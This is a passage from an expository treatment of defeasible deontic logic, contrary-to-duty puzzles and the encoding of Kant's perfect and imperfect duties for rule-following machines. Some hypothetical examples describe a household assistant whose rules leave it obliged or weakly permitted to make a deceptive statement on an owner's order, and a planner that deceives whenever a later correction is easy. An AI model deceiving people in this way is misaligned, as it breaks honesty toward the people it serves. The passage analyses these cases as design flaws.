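q has a definite proof if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules, regardless of any opposing rules. If q has a definite proof, it also has a defeasible one. Otherwise, for q to have a defeasible proof, some rule for q must apply, the opposite of q must have no definite proof, and every rule against q must either have a premise that fails or be weaker than an applicable rule for q.

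The negative tags reverse these conditions. Establishing −Δq requires that q is not a fact and that every strict rule for q has a premise tagged −Δ. Establishing −∂q requires that q has no definite proof and that at least one of three conditions holds: every strict or defeasible rule for q has a premise tagged −∂, ∼q has a definite proof, or some applicable rule for ∼q has no stronger applicable rule against it. The logic does not detect loops, so if the only rule for p is p → p, then p has no proof, but the logic cannot establish −Δp either.

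Tags for obligations carry the subscript O, so +∂_O q means that q is defeasibly obligatory, while +∂_C q means that q is defeasibly the case.

### A duty supported, attacked and reinstated

Suppose Ann agreed to meet Ben at noon and then comes across an injured cyclist. Five rules cover the case:

- r1: agreed →_C promised. Agreeing to a meeting counts as promising.
- r2: promised ⇒_O meet.
- r3: injured ⇒_C emergency. An injured person nearby counts as an emergency.
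- r4: emergency ⇒_O ¬meet. In an emergency Ann ought to stay, and so ought not to go to Ben.
- r5: paramedic ⇒_C ¬emergency. If a paramedic is already treating the injury, it does not count as one.

The rankings are r4 > r2 and r5 > r3.

While the agreement is the only fact, r2 applies and r4 does not, so Ann ought to meet Ben. If the facts also include the injured cyclist, r3 establishes an emergency, r4 applies and beats r2, and Ann ought not to meet him. If a paramedic is there too, the derivation runs like this:

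| Line | Conclusion | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +Δ_C agreed, injured, paramedic | They are facts. |
| 2 | +Δ_C promised | r1 is strict and its premise is in line 1. |
| 3 | +∂_C agreed, injured, paramedic, promised | Whatever has a definite proof has a defeasible one. |
| 4 | −Δ_C emergency | It is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it. |
| 5 | +∂_C ¬emergency | r5 applies and outranks r3, the only rule against it. |
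| 6 | −∂_C emergency | r5 applies, and r3 does not outrank it. |
| 7 | −Δ_O ¬meet | No fact or strict rule forbids the meeting. |
| 8 | +∂_O meet | r2 applies, and r4 fails because of line 6. |

Rule r4 still outranks r2 but does not apply without an emergency, so the obligation returns without any change to the rules or their ranking.

An obligation can also survive an attack because another rule on its side defeats the attacker, since clause 2.3.2 does not require the winning rule to be the one that first supported the conclusion. Antoniou and colleagues describe the rules for and against a conclusion as two teams. In their example, a platypus has fur and is a monotreme, which are reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs and having fur outranks having a bill, the platypus is a mammal, although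 neither rule in favour beats both rules against. However, rules on the same team do not combine their strengths. If Max has two reasons to attend a wedding, one for each of his two aunts, and the inconvenience of going outranks each of them, he stays at home in this logic too.

### Strict rules against each other

Suppose the designers of a household assistant give it two strict rules, "if a statement is false, the assistant ought not to make it" and "if the owner orders a statement, the assistant ought to make it". The owner orders a false statement, and both premises are facts. The condition for +Δ has no clause about opposing rules, so the theory definitely proves both that the assistant ought to make the statement and that it ought not to. By clause 1, both conclusions are also defeasibly provable. Ranking the rules does not remove the conflict, because definite proofs do not use the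 superiority relation.

Antoniou and colleagues show that if the superiority relation has no cycles and a theory defeasibly proves both a statement and its negation, then it definitely proves both, using only facts and strict rules. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) prove a stronger result for obligations: no act is both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles. If rules made an act both obligatory and forbidden, each side would need a stronger rule to beat each rule on the other side, and with finitely many rules the superiority relation would have to contain a cycle. But this version of the logic leaves out strict rules for simplicity, so the result does not cover a machine with strict duties.

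Fewer conclusions follow from the contradiction than would in standard deontic logic, because each conclusion needs its own rule or fact and no general principle derives everything from a contradiction. The assistant has two incompatible duties about one statement, but it doesn't acquire unrelated duties as a result.

An agent can also break a strict duty without creating a contradiction. In Horty's logic, putting "if Ann promised, she meets Ben" among the background facts made her absence contradictory. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, the strict rule "promised →_O meet" implies only that she ought to meet him, not that she does. By staying in bed, Ann therefore violates the duty, which remains in force.

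### Strict rules with uncertain premises

A strict rule gives a definite conclusion only if its premises are definitely provable. If they are only defeasibly provable, the rule can still support a defeasible conclusion under clause 2.1, but opposing rules can defeat it as they can any other rule. Antoniou and colleagues state that strict rules in this role work exactly like defeasible ones and do not automatically outrank them. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, also notes that a strict rule whose premises are defeasibly proved may fail because of an opposing rule that is not weaker. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics (2012)* likewise treats strict and defeasible rules with such premises as only supporting their conclusions, and the superiority relation helps decide which conclusions hold.

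This matters for the assistant because its duty concerns deception, and whether a remark is deceptive is rarely beyond dispute. A false remark may be a joke or a line in a play. Suppose its designers write three rules:

- c1: false ⇒_C deceptive
- s1: deceptive →_O ¬say
- d1: ordered ⇒_O say

The remark is false and the owner has ordered it. Rule c1 makes it only defeasibly deceptive, so s1, the strict rule against deception, applies, but d1, the defeasible rule behind the order, can still block or defeat it. Without a ranking between s1 and d1, each blocks the other and the assistant has no duty either way. If d1 ranks above s1, the assistant ought to deceive, even though s1 is strict.

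Ranking s1 above d1 restores the duty, but the designers must do the same for every rule that could oppose it. If somebody later adds an opposing rule and forgets to rank it, that rule will block the duty. The duty is open to defeat in this way because a strict rule gives only a defeasible conclusion when the classification it depends on is defeasible. The designers could instead make c1 strict, so that a remark known to be false is definitely deceptive, but the assistant would then be forbidden to tell jokes or read fiction aloud as a character.

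Antoniou and colleagues concede that this double role of strict rules may look confusing. They recommend rewriting a theory so that each strict rule becomes two rules, one used only in definite proofs and a defeasible one that competes with other rules. Applied work sometimes describes strict rules more simply. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) write that the conclusion of a strict rule always follows if its premises are true. Under the proof conditions above, the theory must also prove the premises definitely.

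### Weak permission, strong permission and defeaters

Governatori and colleagues call the mere absence of a contrary duty weak permission. They define q as weakly permitted when the tagged literal −∂_O ∼q follows from the theory. Whatever is obligatory is also weakly permitted.

Weak permission can come from a conflict between rules as well as from the absence of a rule. In one of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires entry in an emergency. If both apply and neither outranks the other, the theory proves neither obligation, so the driver may enter or stay out. By the same reasoning, the assistant with unranked rules is weakly permitted to deceive, although no rule permits it, because the unresolved conflict blocks even a strict duty not to deceive.

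Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, say that designers of legal logics have to decide whether to derive permissions from conflicting norms. Such permissions could be used as a warning. Waldner and colleagues simulated a robot arm pushing a cube across a grid whose centre cell the cube must normally avoid. When a sign turns red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another still forbids it. Being in the centre and being outside it both become weakly permitted, which triggers a further rule obliging the robot not to move.

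A strong permission comes from an explicit norm. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. Governatori and colleagues point out that a rule for the opposite obligation is a poor way to write the exception. If that rule outranks the ban, drivers at the sign have a duty to make a U-turn. A defeater avoids this. In their example, a rule forbids private cars on polluted weekends, and the defeater "weekend, emergency ⇝_O use car" blocks the ban in an emergency, so nobody has a duty either to leave the car at home or to drive. A permissive rule, written ⇒_P, has much the same effect but explicitly derives a permission, which other rules can use as a premise. Two permissive rules never conflict, since an agent may have permission both to do something and not to do it.

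Ben's telephone call releasing Ann from her promise could be represented by such a defeater, "released ⇝_O ¬meet". The defeater would block her duty unless r2 outranked it, because the duty follows only if every applicable rule against it is defeated.

Governatori and colleagues compare such permissions to undercutting, but Horty's exclusion disables one named default, while a defeater opposes a conclusion whichever rule supports it. Suppose Ann had also promised Ben's sister to meet Ben. In Horty's logic, Ben's call excludes the default based on the promise to him and leaves the other in force. In defeasible logic, the defeater blocks the duty to meet Ben on both grounds, unless the rule based on the promise to his sister outranks the defeater.

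Versions of the logic also disagree about whether a defeater can bring a duty back. Suppose the cyclist's condition is still an emergency, but a paramedic tells Ann that she may leave, and we treat this as a defeater in favour of meeting Ben that outranks r4. In the logic of Antoniou and colleagues, the defeater cancels her duty to stay away but cannot restore her duty to go, because clause 2.3.2 allows only strict and defeasible rules to counterattack. They think that a rule which supports no conclusion should not help to establish one. For instance, penguins do not fly, and learning that a penguin is genetically altered and *might* fly does not show that it does. Governatori and colleagues allow any type of rule to counterattack an obligation, so in their version Ann's promise binds her again. This seems the better result, since she no longer has a reason to break her word. The same five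 rules can therefore impose different duties depending on which version a piece of software uses. The documentation of Flora-2, a programming system that includes a form of defeasible reasoning, warns that many versions have appeared since 1994 and that they differ in subtle ways hidden in their proof theories.

### The cost of drawing conclusions

Maher proves that a program can compute all conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size. Sceptical reasoning in default logic, by contrast, is co-NP-hard even when the facts are literals and the defaults have a very simple form, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

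Governatori and colleagues show that the running time stays linear when obligations and permissions are added. Their algorithm settles one literal at a time and deletes it from the remaining rules. Each deletion removes an occurrence of a literal that the program never has to examine again, so there cannot be more deletions than there were occurrences at the start.

These results apply to rules without variables. A rule about every bird or every promise stands for one rule per individual, and a rule with two variables stands for one rule per pair, so a short set of rules can become long before reasoning begins. In Maher's example, five rule schemas and two birds produce nine rules.

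The speed made practical programs possible early on. Antoniou and colleagues mention Deimos, which answers queries about theories with hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules, and Delores, which computes every conclusion. The dissertation on defeasible detachment used d-Prolog. Neufeld uses the theorem prover SPINdle, which takes a deontic theory and returns its literals with their tags. It runs inside a normative supervisor, a module that checks what a learning agent does.

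More recent implementations use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem with rules and constraints, and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) encodes the logic as a meta-program, which treats a theory's rules as data, and tests its performance on benchmarks. Waldner and colleagues run their robot's rules on this implementation. Cabalar and Moar's deontic reasoner, deolingo, uses a different logic, which they translate into answer set programs.

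In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) also use answer set programming, but without defeasible deontic logic, which they describe as an exception among deontic logics because most lack defeasibility and efficient provers. They write each obligation as a constraint that the solver may violate for a penalty. Constraints at a higher level always take priority, so when an emergency conflicts with a dinner appointment, helping at level 3 overrides dinner at level 2. Penalties at the same level add up, so three minor obligations with a penalty of 1 each can together equal a major one with a penalty of 3. Adding penalties makes it possible to represent the case of Max's two aunts, which Horty's ranking and the superiority relation can represent only with an extra rule. But it also allows enough small considerations to outweigh a serious duty, unless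 the designers put that duty on a level of its own.

### One set of conclusions where Horty has several

When two unranked defaults conflict, default logic produces two extensions. In defeasible logic, the two conflicting rules block each other and neither conclusion follows. Maher, following Nute, calls this a central difference between the two approaches. Because defeasible logic produces only one set of conclusions, there is no need to choose between sceptical and credulous reasoning.

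The result resembles Horty's sceptical account but is more cautious. In the disputed inheritance case, the sceptical account concludes that you will inherit from one parent or the other. Defeasible logic tests separately whether the money will come from your mother and whether it will come from your father. The siblings' reports block each other on both points, so no rule for inheriting has a proved premise, and the logic does not derive that you should put down a deposit on the yacht. This fits Horty's own doubts about the case.

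The same caution is less attractive for the person who promised dinner to both twins, since even Horty's sceptical account obliges her to dine with one of them. A basic defeasible rule cannot have "one or the other" as its conclusion. When the rules make the two dinners mutually exclusive, the rules for the two promises defeat each other, so neither dinner is obligatory and the logic allows her to stay at home.

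Strict rules bring defeasible logic closer to the credulous account. If both promises were definitely established and the rules deriving obligations from them were strict, the logic would prove that she ought to dine with each twin and that she ought not to. She would then violate one of these duties whatever she did. Kant denied that duties could conflict in this way.

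## Contrary-to-duty obligations: violation versus exception

A person who has promised dinner to each of a pair of twins on the same evening will owe one of them an apology. She owes it only because she has broken a promise, so it is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A machine that follows rules needs such obligations too, since it will sometimes fail to do what it ought to do. They are a problem for deontic logic because the broken duty has to stay in force alongside the new one.

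### Chisholm's four sentences

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out the problem in 1963 with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". In standard deontic logic, the O in a conditional obligation can cover the whole conditional, as in O(g → t), or only its second half, as in g → Ot. That gives four ways to write the second and third sentences, and each one either makes the set inconsistent or makes one sentence follow from another.

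| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other. |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The third follows from the first. |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | The second follows from the fourth. |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | The third follows from the first, and the second from the fourth. |

The first row is closest to Chisholm's wording. Its contradiction takes four steps:

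1. O(g ∧ (g → t)). From the first two sentences, by aggregation.
2. Ot. From line 1, by inheritance.
3. O¬t. From the third and fourth sentences.
4. ¬O¬t. From line 2, by axiom D. This contradicts line 3.

In the second row, g entails ¬g → ¬t, because a conditional with a false condition is true. By inheritance, Og therefore entails O(¬g → ¬t). It entails O(¬g → t) for the same reason, so the formula gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. In the third row, g → Ot is true whatever Jones's duties are, because he does not go.

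The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups most of the proposed solutions by whether they change the operator for obligation, the connective "if", the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. Adding times works well for the Jones example because the conflicting duties never hold at the same moment. Until it is too late to set out, Jones ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. After that, he can no longer go, and he ought not to tell them that he is coming.

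### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle is harder. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and m for "Smith kills Jones gently", and suppose k is true.

1. O¬k. Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. k → Om. If he kills him, he ought to do it gently.
3. k. He kills him.
4. Om. From 2 and 3.
5. Ok. From 4 by inheritance, since killing gently entails killing.

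Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other under axiom D. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, point out that assigning times to the duties does not remove the contradiction, because Smith breaks the first duty and fulfils the second with the same act. Treating the condition of a duty as a circumstance and its content as an act also fails, since killing and killing gently are both acts. Giving up inheritance would block line 5, but then a duty not to kill would no longer imply a duty not to kill by strangling.

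Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to how standard deontic logic sorts possible worlds. A world is either acceptable or not, and every world in which Smith kills is unacceptable, so the logic cannot rank a gentle killing above a brutal one.

### Auditing a holiday cottage

Prakken and Sergot separate violations from exceptions with three rules for holiday cottages:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
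3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Rule 2 covers owners who break rule 1, whereas rule 3 is an exception to rule 1. An inspector who visits six cottages should report the following:

| Cottage | Fence | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | None | No breach |
| Inland | White | Breach of rule 1; the owner has followed rule 2 |
| Inland | Green | Breach of rules 1 and 2 |
| By the sea | None | No breach |
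| By the sea | White | No breach |
| By the sea | Green | No breach of rule 1; rule 2 is open to interpretation |

In the last case, rule 2 as worded covers any fence, so a green one by the sea would break it. But if rule 2 is meant to limit the damage when somebody breaks rule 1, it does not apply where rule 1 does not hold. Hatschka and colleagues read it the second way and let the owner by the sea choose any colour.

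Some logicians have kept the rules consistent by letting rule 2 block rule 1 whenever there is a fence. The inspector's report on the inland cottage with a white fence then changes to "no breach". Prakken and Sergot object that any fine for breaking rule 1 is still due, and that violating a duty does not make it inapplicable. If the white fence counted as an exception, anyone could put up a fence and avoid the fine by painting it white.

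The mistake is easy to make because rule 2 looks like an exception. Its condition is narrower than rule 1's, and it requires something rule 1 forbids. A logic that always prefers the more specific rule would let rule 2 defeat rule 1, just as a rule about penguins defeats a rule about birds. But the condition of rule 2 is itself a breach of rule 1, while having a cottage by the sea breaks no rule.

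Hatschka and colleagues therefore write the two kinds of rule differently in their answer set programs. An exception removes the penalty that the solver normally incurs for leaving a duty out, while a contrary-to-duty rule adds a second penalty that applies only when the agent has not done what the first duty required. But the programs also forbid any solution in which the agent does something prohibited. Once an inland cottage has a fence, the solver has to drop the prohibition and incur the penalty, which is then the only sign of the breach. The solver incurs the same kind of penalty when a dinner appointment gives way to an emergency, so the penalty alone does not show whether a duty was breached or outweighed by something more important.

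### Cancelling and overshadowing

In van der Torre and Tan's terms, a fence inland only overshadows rule 1. The owner still has a duty not to have a fence, but that duty no longer helps her choose a colour. By the sea, rule 3 cancels the duty. Van der Torre and Tan describe cancelling as the effect of another conditional obligation, but here a permission has the same effect.

Horty's definitions, applied directly, do not preserve an overshadowed duty. Suppose rule 1 is a default that supports having no fence, and the background facts include a fence. The default contradicts the facts in every scenario, so it is never binding. Every extension also contains the facts, and an agent ought to do whatever the extensions contain, so on both the credulous and the sceptical account there ought to be a fence. This might be acceptable to someone who takes the fence as settled and asks only what to do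 next, but an inspector needs the answer that there ought to be no fence. To get it, she would have to leave the fence out of the facts, work out the duties, and then compare them with what she sees. This only works if she can tell the breach from the facts that must stay in, such as the cottage's being by the sea.

Parent and van der Torre include violation detection and compliance detection among the inference patterns in their survey of deontic logics. A logic can avoid contradiction in all the standard puzzles and still fail to detect violations.

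### Obligation given a circumstance

One repair attaches a circumstance to every obligation. Instead of Op, logicians write O(p | q), which means "given q, it ought to be that p". This is called dyadic obligation because the operator takes two statements. Prakken and Sergot, building on work by Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, rank possible worlds from better to worse. O(p | q) holds if and only if p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. For an unconditional obligation, q is a tautology, so p must be true in the best of all the worlds.

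For an inland cottage, the world with no fence is best, the one with a white fence is second best, and the one with a green fence is worst.

- O(no fence) holds, because the best world of all has no fence.
- O(white | fence) holds, because the better of the two worlds with a fence has a white one.
- If the owner puts up a white fence, the ranking stays the same, so both obligations still hold. She has broken the first and complied with the second.

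Forrester's puzzle has the same solution. The best worlds contain no killing, and in the best worlds with a killing, the killing is gentle. No contradiction arises because, in this logic, plain Om does not follow from k and "given k, it ought to be that m". On Prakken and Sergot's reading, the circumstance after the bar is something the agent treats as settled when she decides what to do. Smith may treat it as settled that he will kill, but it need not be settled under the moral code, which can still forbid the killing.

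Rule 3 is harder to represent. Suppose the ranking compares every pair of worlds, and rule 1 applies to cottages in general, so the best worlds overall have no fences. For a fence to be permissible by the sea, at least one of the best seaside worlds must have one. But if any seaside world were among the best overall, then all the best seaside worlds would be, and none of them would have a fence. So no seaside world is among the best overall, and the logic implies that the cottage ought not to be by the sea, even though rule 3 only makes being by the sea an excuse for having a fence.

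This result supports Prakken and Sergot's view that these logics do not represent prima facie obligations. Other logicians have used them for that purpose, understandably, since the logics do not allow one to infer from "promises ought to be kept" that promises to do immoral things ought to be kept. But the ranking measures only how bad things are, and an exception need not be bad.

One way to handle an exception is to write it into the circumstance, as in O(no fence | inland). In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan instead give each obligation an "unless" clause, which works like the consistency condition in Reiter's default rules. In *DefDiode*, Tan and van der Torre (1995) rank worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are. A seaside cottage with a fence can then be unusual without being worse than one inland.

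Prakken and Sergot also want duties unrelated to a breach to survive it, since a household assistant that has told one lie should not thereby be free to steal. The definition of O(p | q) does not guarantee this. Suppose people ought not to offer each other cigarettes. The definition allows the best worlds with a killing to be worlds where someone also offers a cigarette, so the duty about cigarettes may lapse for murderers. Prakken and Sergot tried to make unrelated duties carry over in an earlier system, but it also allowed unwanted inferences. They conclude that the usual semantic tools are not enough and sketch a nonmonotonic consequence relation, in which secondary duties still do not defeat primary ones.

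José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a dyadic logic that assigns obligations to each circumstance without using a ranking. It has separate operators for actual duties, which depend on the options still open to the agent, and ideal duties, which depend on the options open in principle. If an inland fence cannot come down, its owner has an actual duty to have it white and is in breach of her ideal duty to have no fence. The logic thus specifies what she should do now, which the ranking alone did not, and keeps the breach on record. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses it to formalise Kant's universal law test.

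### Chains of duties and reparations

Governatori and Rotolo developed a different repair, which defeasible deontic logic has adopted. A single rule lists a duty and then what the agent owes if she breaches it, separated by the sign ⊗:

```
premises ⇒_O c1 ⊗ c2 ⊗ c3
```

If the premises hold and no opposing rule blocks the conclusion, c1 is obligatory. The next item, c2, becomes obligatory only if the theory proves both that c1 is obligatory and that c1 is not the case. In the same way, c3 becomes obligatory only if the agent also fails to do c2. For the cottage, two rules are enough:

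- k1: ⇒_O ¬fence ⊗ white
- k2: sea ⇒_P fence, where k2 outranks k1

For an inland cottage with a green fence, the derivation runs as follows:

| Line | Conclusion | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +∂_O ¬fence | k1 has no premises, and k2 fails because the cottage is inland. |
| 2 | +∂_C fence | It is a fact, so the owner is in breach of line 1. |
| 3 | +∂_O white | The first duty in k1 is in force, and the owner has breached it. |
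| 4 | +∂_C ¬white | It is a fact, so she is in breach of line 3 as well. |

If the fence is white, the first three lines are the same, but the owner has complied with line 3. By the sea, k2 defeats k1, so the owner has no duty to do without a fence. The chain then never reaches its second item, and the owner may choose any colour. A separate rule, "fence ⇒_O white", would require a white fence by the sea too.

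The theory proves that the inland owner ought to have no fence and also that her fence ought to be white. In standard deontic logic these obligations would conflict, because a white fence is a fence. Here they do not, because the logic does not treat whatever an obligation entails as obligatory too. This also solves Forrester's puzzle, but it brings back the difficulty about strangling, because a theory that forbids killing will forbid strangling only if someone adds a rule that strangling a person counts as killing.

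A reparation's position in a chain determines which violations it compensates for. Under ¬fence ⊗ white ⊗ fine, the owner of a white fence owes no fine, because she has complied with the second item. If the fine is due whatever the fence's colour, as Prakken and Sergot suppose, it needs a separate chain, ¬fence ⊗ fine.

A chain does not weaken its first duty. Suppose a household assistant has the rule "do not deceive ⊗ correct the false belief". Once it has deceived someone, it must correct the belief, but the duty not to deceive remains in force and the assistant is still in breach of it. A strict duty can therefore have consequences for its breach without becoming prima facie. However, a planner that treats a repaired breach as good enough may deceive whenever a later correction is easy.

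Violating a duty need not automatically create a claim to a remedy. Dong, van der Torre and Yu, in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, model two arrangements. In the first, the claim arises as soon as someone leaves a duty unfulfilled and no exception applies, so Ann owes Ben a remedy the moment she fails to appear at the café without an excuse. In the second, the claim arises only if the person with the right chooses to recognise the violation, so Ann owes Ben nothing further until he treats her absence as a wrong.

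### A default calculus from 2025

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, return to default logic but derive facts, obligations and permissions separately. They write each norm as a rule of inference with two lists attached, one of conditions that the reasoner must be able to prove and one of constraints that she must not be able to prove. A derivation that violates either list is only a "paraproof" and does not establish its conclusion.

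They handle an exception by adding it to the constraints of the rule it limits. In their version of the fence example, people with dogs are exempt, so the rule against fences has "you have a dog" among its constraints. The prohibition no longer follows once the facts include a dog.

Piazza and Sabatini treat breaches differently. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it for approval. They require obligations to be consistent with the facts. Given that the manager has not reviewed the budget, the calculus proves that she ought not to submit it, but this requirement stops it from proving that she ought to have reviewed it. That duty still follows when the reasoner does not assume that she has failed to review the budget. They treat Forrester's puzzle the same way.

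The calculus therefore blocks a duty for different reasons in the two cases. Yet under it, given all the facts, neither a manager who ignored the review nor one excused by an exception has a duty to carry it out. An auditor who looked only at the conclusions could not tell the two managers apart.

In Piazza and Sabatini's parking example, one norm forbids double-parking, and a second fines anyone who double-parks when they ought not to. The second norm therefore has two premises, a fact and an obligation. The first norm need not be consistent with the facts, so the obligation still holds when a driver violates it, and the fine follows. If the first norm had an exception for ambulances, an ambulance driver would have no obligation to avoid double-parking, so the second norm would lack a premise and the driver would owe nothing. The calculus can thus distinguish a violation from an exception,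 but only if its users choose the right constraints for each norm.

The cottage rules would produce correct fines if written the same way. The duty to have a white fence is harder to combine with the prohibition, because that duty requires a fence. In Piazza and Sabatini's version, each of the two obligations has a proof, but their conjunction has only a paraproof.

The calculus is credulous, and Piazza and Sabatini show that adding a norm never removes an obligation the calculus already accepts. A new norm that conflicts with an old one can produce a rival extension, but it cannot defeat the old norm. Creating an exception requires changing the old norm's constraints. This protects a strict duty from rules added later for another purpose, whereas a superiority relation does not. Piazza and Sabatini note that a version of the calculus with priorities between norms would lose this protection.

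## Perfect duties as strict rules and imperfect duties as defeasible rules

A designer could match Kant's two kinds of duty to the two kinds of rule in defeasible deontic logic, writing each perfect duty as a strict rule and each imperfect duty as a defeasible rule. Making only the perfect duties strict would still be stricter than usual. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes it as common understanding that ethical rules are default rules, meaning that they tolerate exceptions.

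### The footnote on exceptions

The best evidence for the match is a footnote in the *Groundwork* (4:421), where Kant says that a perfect duty allows no exception in the interest of inclination, his word for what the agent happens to want. He does not say there what an imperfect duty allows. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, argues that imperfect duties must allow such exceptions, since otherwise Kant would have had no reason to distinguish the two kinds in this way. Thomas Hill reads Kant similarly, holding that we may sometimes pass up a chance to help merely because we prefer to do something else (summarised in Wilson 2017, *Balancing commitments*).

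Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld deny this. Timmermann points out that Kant rules out exceptions to perfect duties without thereby allowing them for imperfect ones. Kleingeld thinks Kant was just arranging his examples and left the division of duties for a later book. Galvin replies that Kant commits himself in the same footnote to perfect duties towards oneself as well as towards others, so he can have postponed only the full classification. In *Was versteht Kant unter einer „Ausnahme“?*, Zimmermann (2023) argues that exceptionless validity cannot distinguish perfect duties, because Kant held that all duties are valid without exception. He concludes that "exception" has another meaning in the footnote. If Zimmermann is right, the footnote does not support writing imperfect duties as rules with exceptions.

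Timmermann and Kleingeld rely mainly on a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant writes that ethical laws prescribe maxims and leave latitude about how to act and how much to do. He adds that this only permits limiting one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general, and does not permit exceptions to the maxim. Galvin takes limiting one duty by another to be an example of latitude, not the only permitted case. He says in a footnote that Kant would have used the word *nur* ("only") to state a necessary condition, and that the word is missing, but the German sentence he quotes in another footnote contains it. His better argument is that someone who does less on a particular evening is using the latitude Kant has just granted, and so makes no exception to the maxim.

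The evidence from other texts is mixed. Kant writes that failing to fulfil an imperfect duty shows a lack of moral worth but is not in itself culpable unless the agent makes it a principle. In notes taken at his lectures, he mentions ignoring a case of distress that he had no obligation to relieve, and Galvin observes that on Timmermann's view there could hardly be such a case. In a draft of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, however, Kant says that a wide duty commands as much as is possible under the given conditions. Galvin finds this very hard to reconcile with his own reading and discounts it because Kant left it out of the published book, although Kant did not publish the lecture notes either.

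For Timmermann, an agent who ought to give may choose between two equally effective charities but must part with the money. Galvin also objects that perfect duties allow the same kind of choice. Someone who owes five dollars may pay in cash or by cheque, but can't settle the debt with a one-dollar bill. So if latitude distinguishes imperfect duties from perfect ones, it must include latitude about how much to do. This seems right, though it doesn't follow that an agent may sometimes do nothing.

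Hope separates three distinctions that readers often treat as one. The type of contradiction a maxim produces determines whether a duty is perfect or imperfect. A duty is essential if an agent can never pass over a chance to fulfil it and still live as morality requires. Some duties also admit of degrees of virtue, while others do not. How a duty is classified under one distinction does not determine how it is classified under the others. Helping is an imperfect duty, but if a stranger collapses in front of you and a phone call would save him, you cannot pass over the chance to help. Someone who spends years exposing police violence fulfils the perfect duty to reject violence more fully than most people do. None of Hope's distinctions concerns whether one rule can defeat another, which is the difference between strict and defeasible rules.

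### Ten chances to help

Suppose Ann has ten chances to help someone in a month. The third conflicts with her promise to be somewhere else, and the eighth would require her to lie. At the sixth, a man collapses in front of her and she could call an ambulance. The other seven are ordinary, such as doing a neighbour's shopping.

One way to encode beneficence is a defeasible rule for each chance, with *i* running from 1 to 10:

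```
chance_i ⇒_O help_i
```

Rules about promises and lies defeat it at the third and eighth chances. Eight obligations then follow from the theory, and Ann violates one whenever she stays in to read instead.

The alternative is a strict duty to adopt an end, with a statement of what having that end involves:

```
→_O end
end → help_1 ∨ help_2 ∨ help_4 ∨ help_5 ∨ help_6 ∨ help_7 ∨ help_9 ∨ help_10
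```

The second line is the existential claim that anyone who has made other people's happiness her end helps on at least one of the eight occasions when nothing forbids it. Its conclusion contains an "or", so this encoding needs a richer logic than basic defeasible deontic logic. Standard deontic logic is enough if the second line counts as a necessary truth, because the obligation to help at least once then follows by inheritance.

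| Ann's month | A rule for each chance | A duty to adopt the end |
|---|---|---|
| She helps at all eight chances | No breach | No breach |
| She calls the ambulance and helps twice more | Five breaches | No breach |
| She walks past the man but helps three times | Five breaches | No breach, though she may not have the end |
| She never helps | Eight breaches | Breach |

The rule for each chance fits Timmermann's and Kleingeld's views. For Timmermann, an imperfect duty gives a reason that becomes an actual obligation if and only if no weightier moral reason or physical impossibility defeats it. This is close to the definition of a defeasible rule. The duty to adopt the end fits Galvin's and Hill's views, because Ann can have the end and still spend some evenings reading. The more demanding reading of imperfect duties therefore calls for defeasible rules, while the more permissive one calls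 for a strict rule about ends.

A designer who prefers the permissive reading might keep the defeasible rule and add a higher-ranked rule that permits Ann not to help whenever she would rather do something else. But if she would always rather read, the new rule applies at every opportunity to help, so it permits her to go through life without helping anyone. Kant's argument about beneficence rules out this policy. Galvin's latitude applies to her conduct as a whole, and a rule that applies to one opportunity at a time can't represent it.

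The existential claim, however, requires too little. Galvin says that a five-dollar cheque from Elon Musk to a charity would hardly count as beneficence, and one small favour in a month is weak evidence that Ann cares about other people's happiness. The designer could require three acts, or five, but Kant says that no specific limits can be set. The theory should also include a strict rule from having the end to calling an ambulance for the man who collapses, because on Hope's account someone who could easily save a life and chooses not to has not adopted the end at all. Finally, an auditor using the existential claim cannot report a breach until Ann has missed her last chance to help, and in practice nobody knows which chance is the last.

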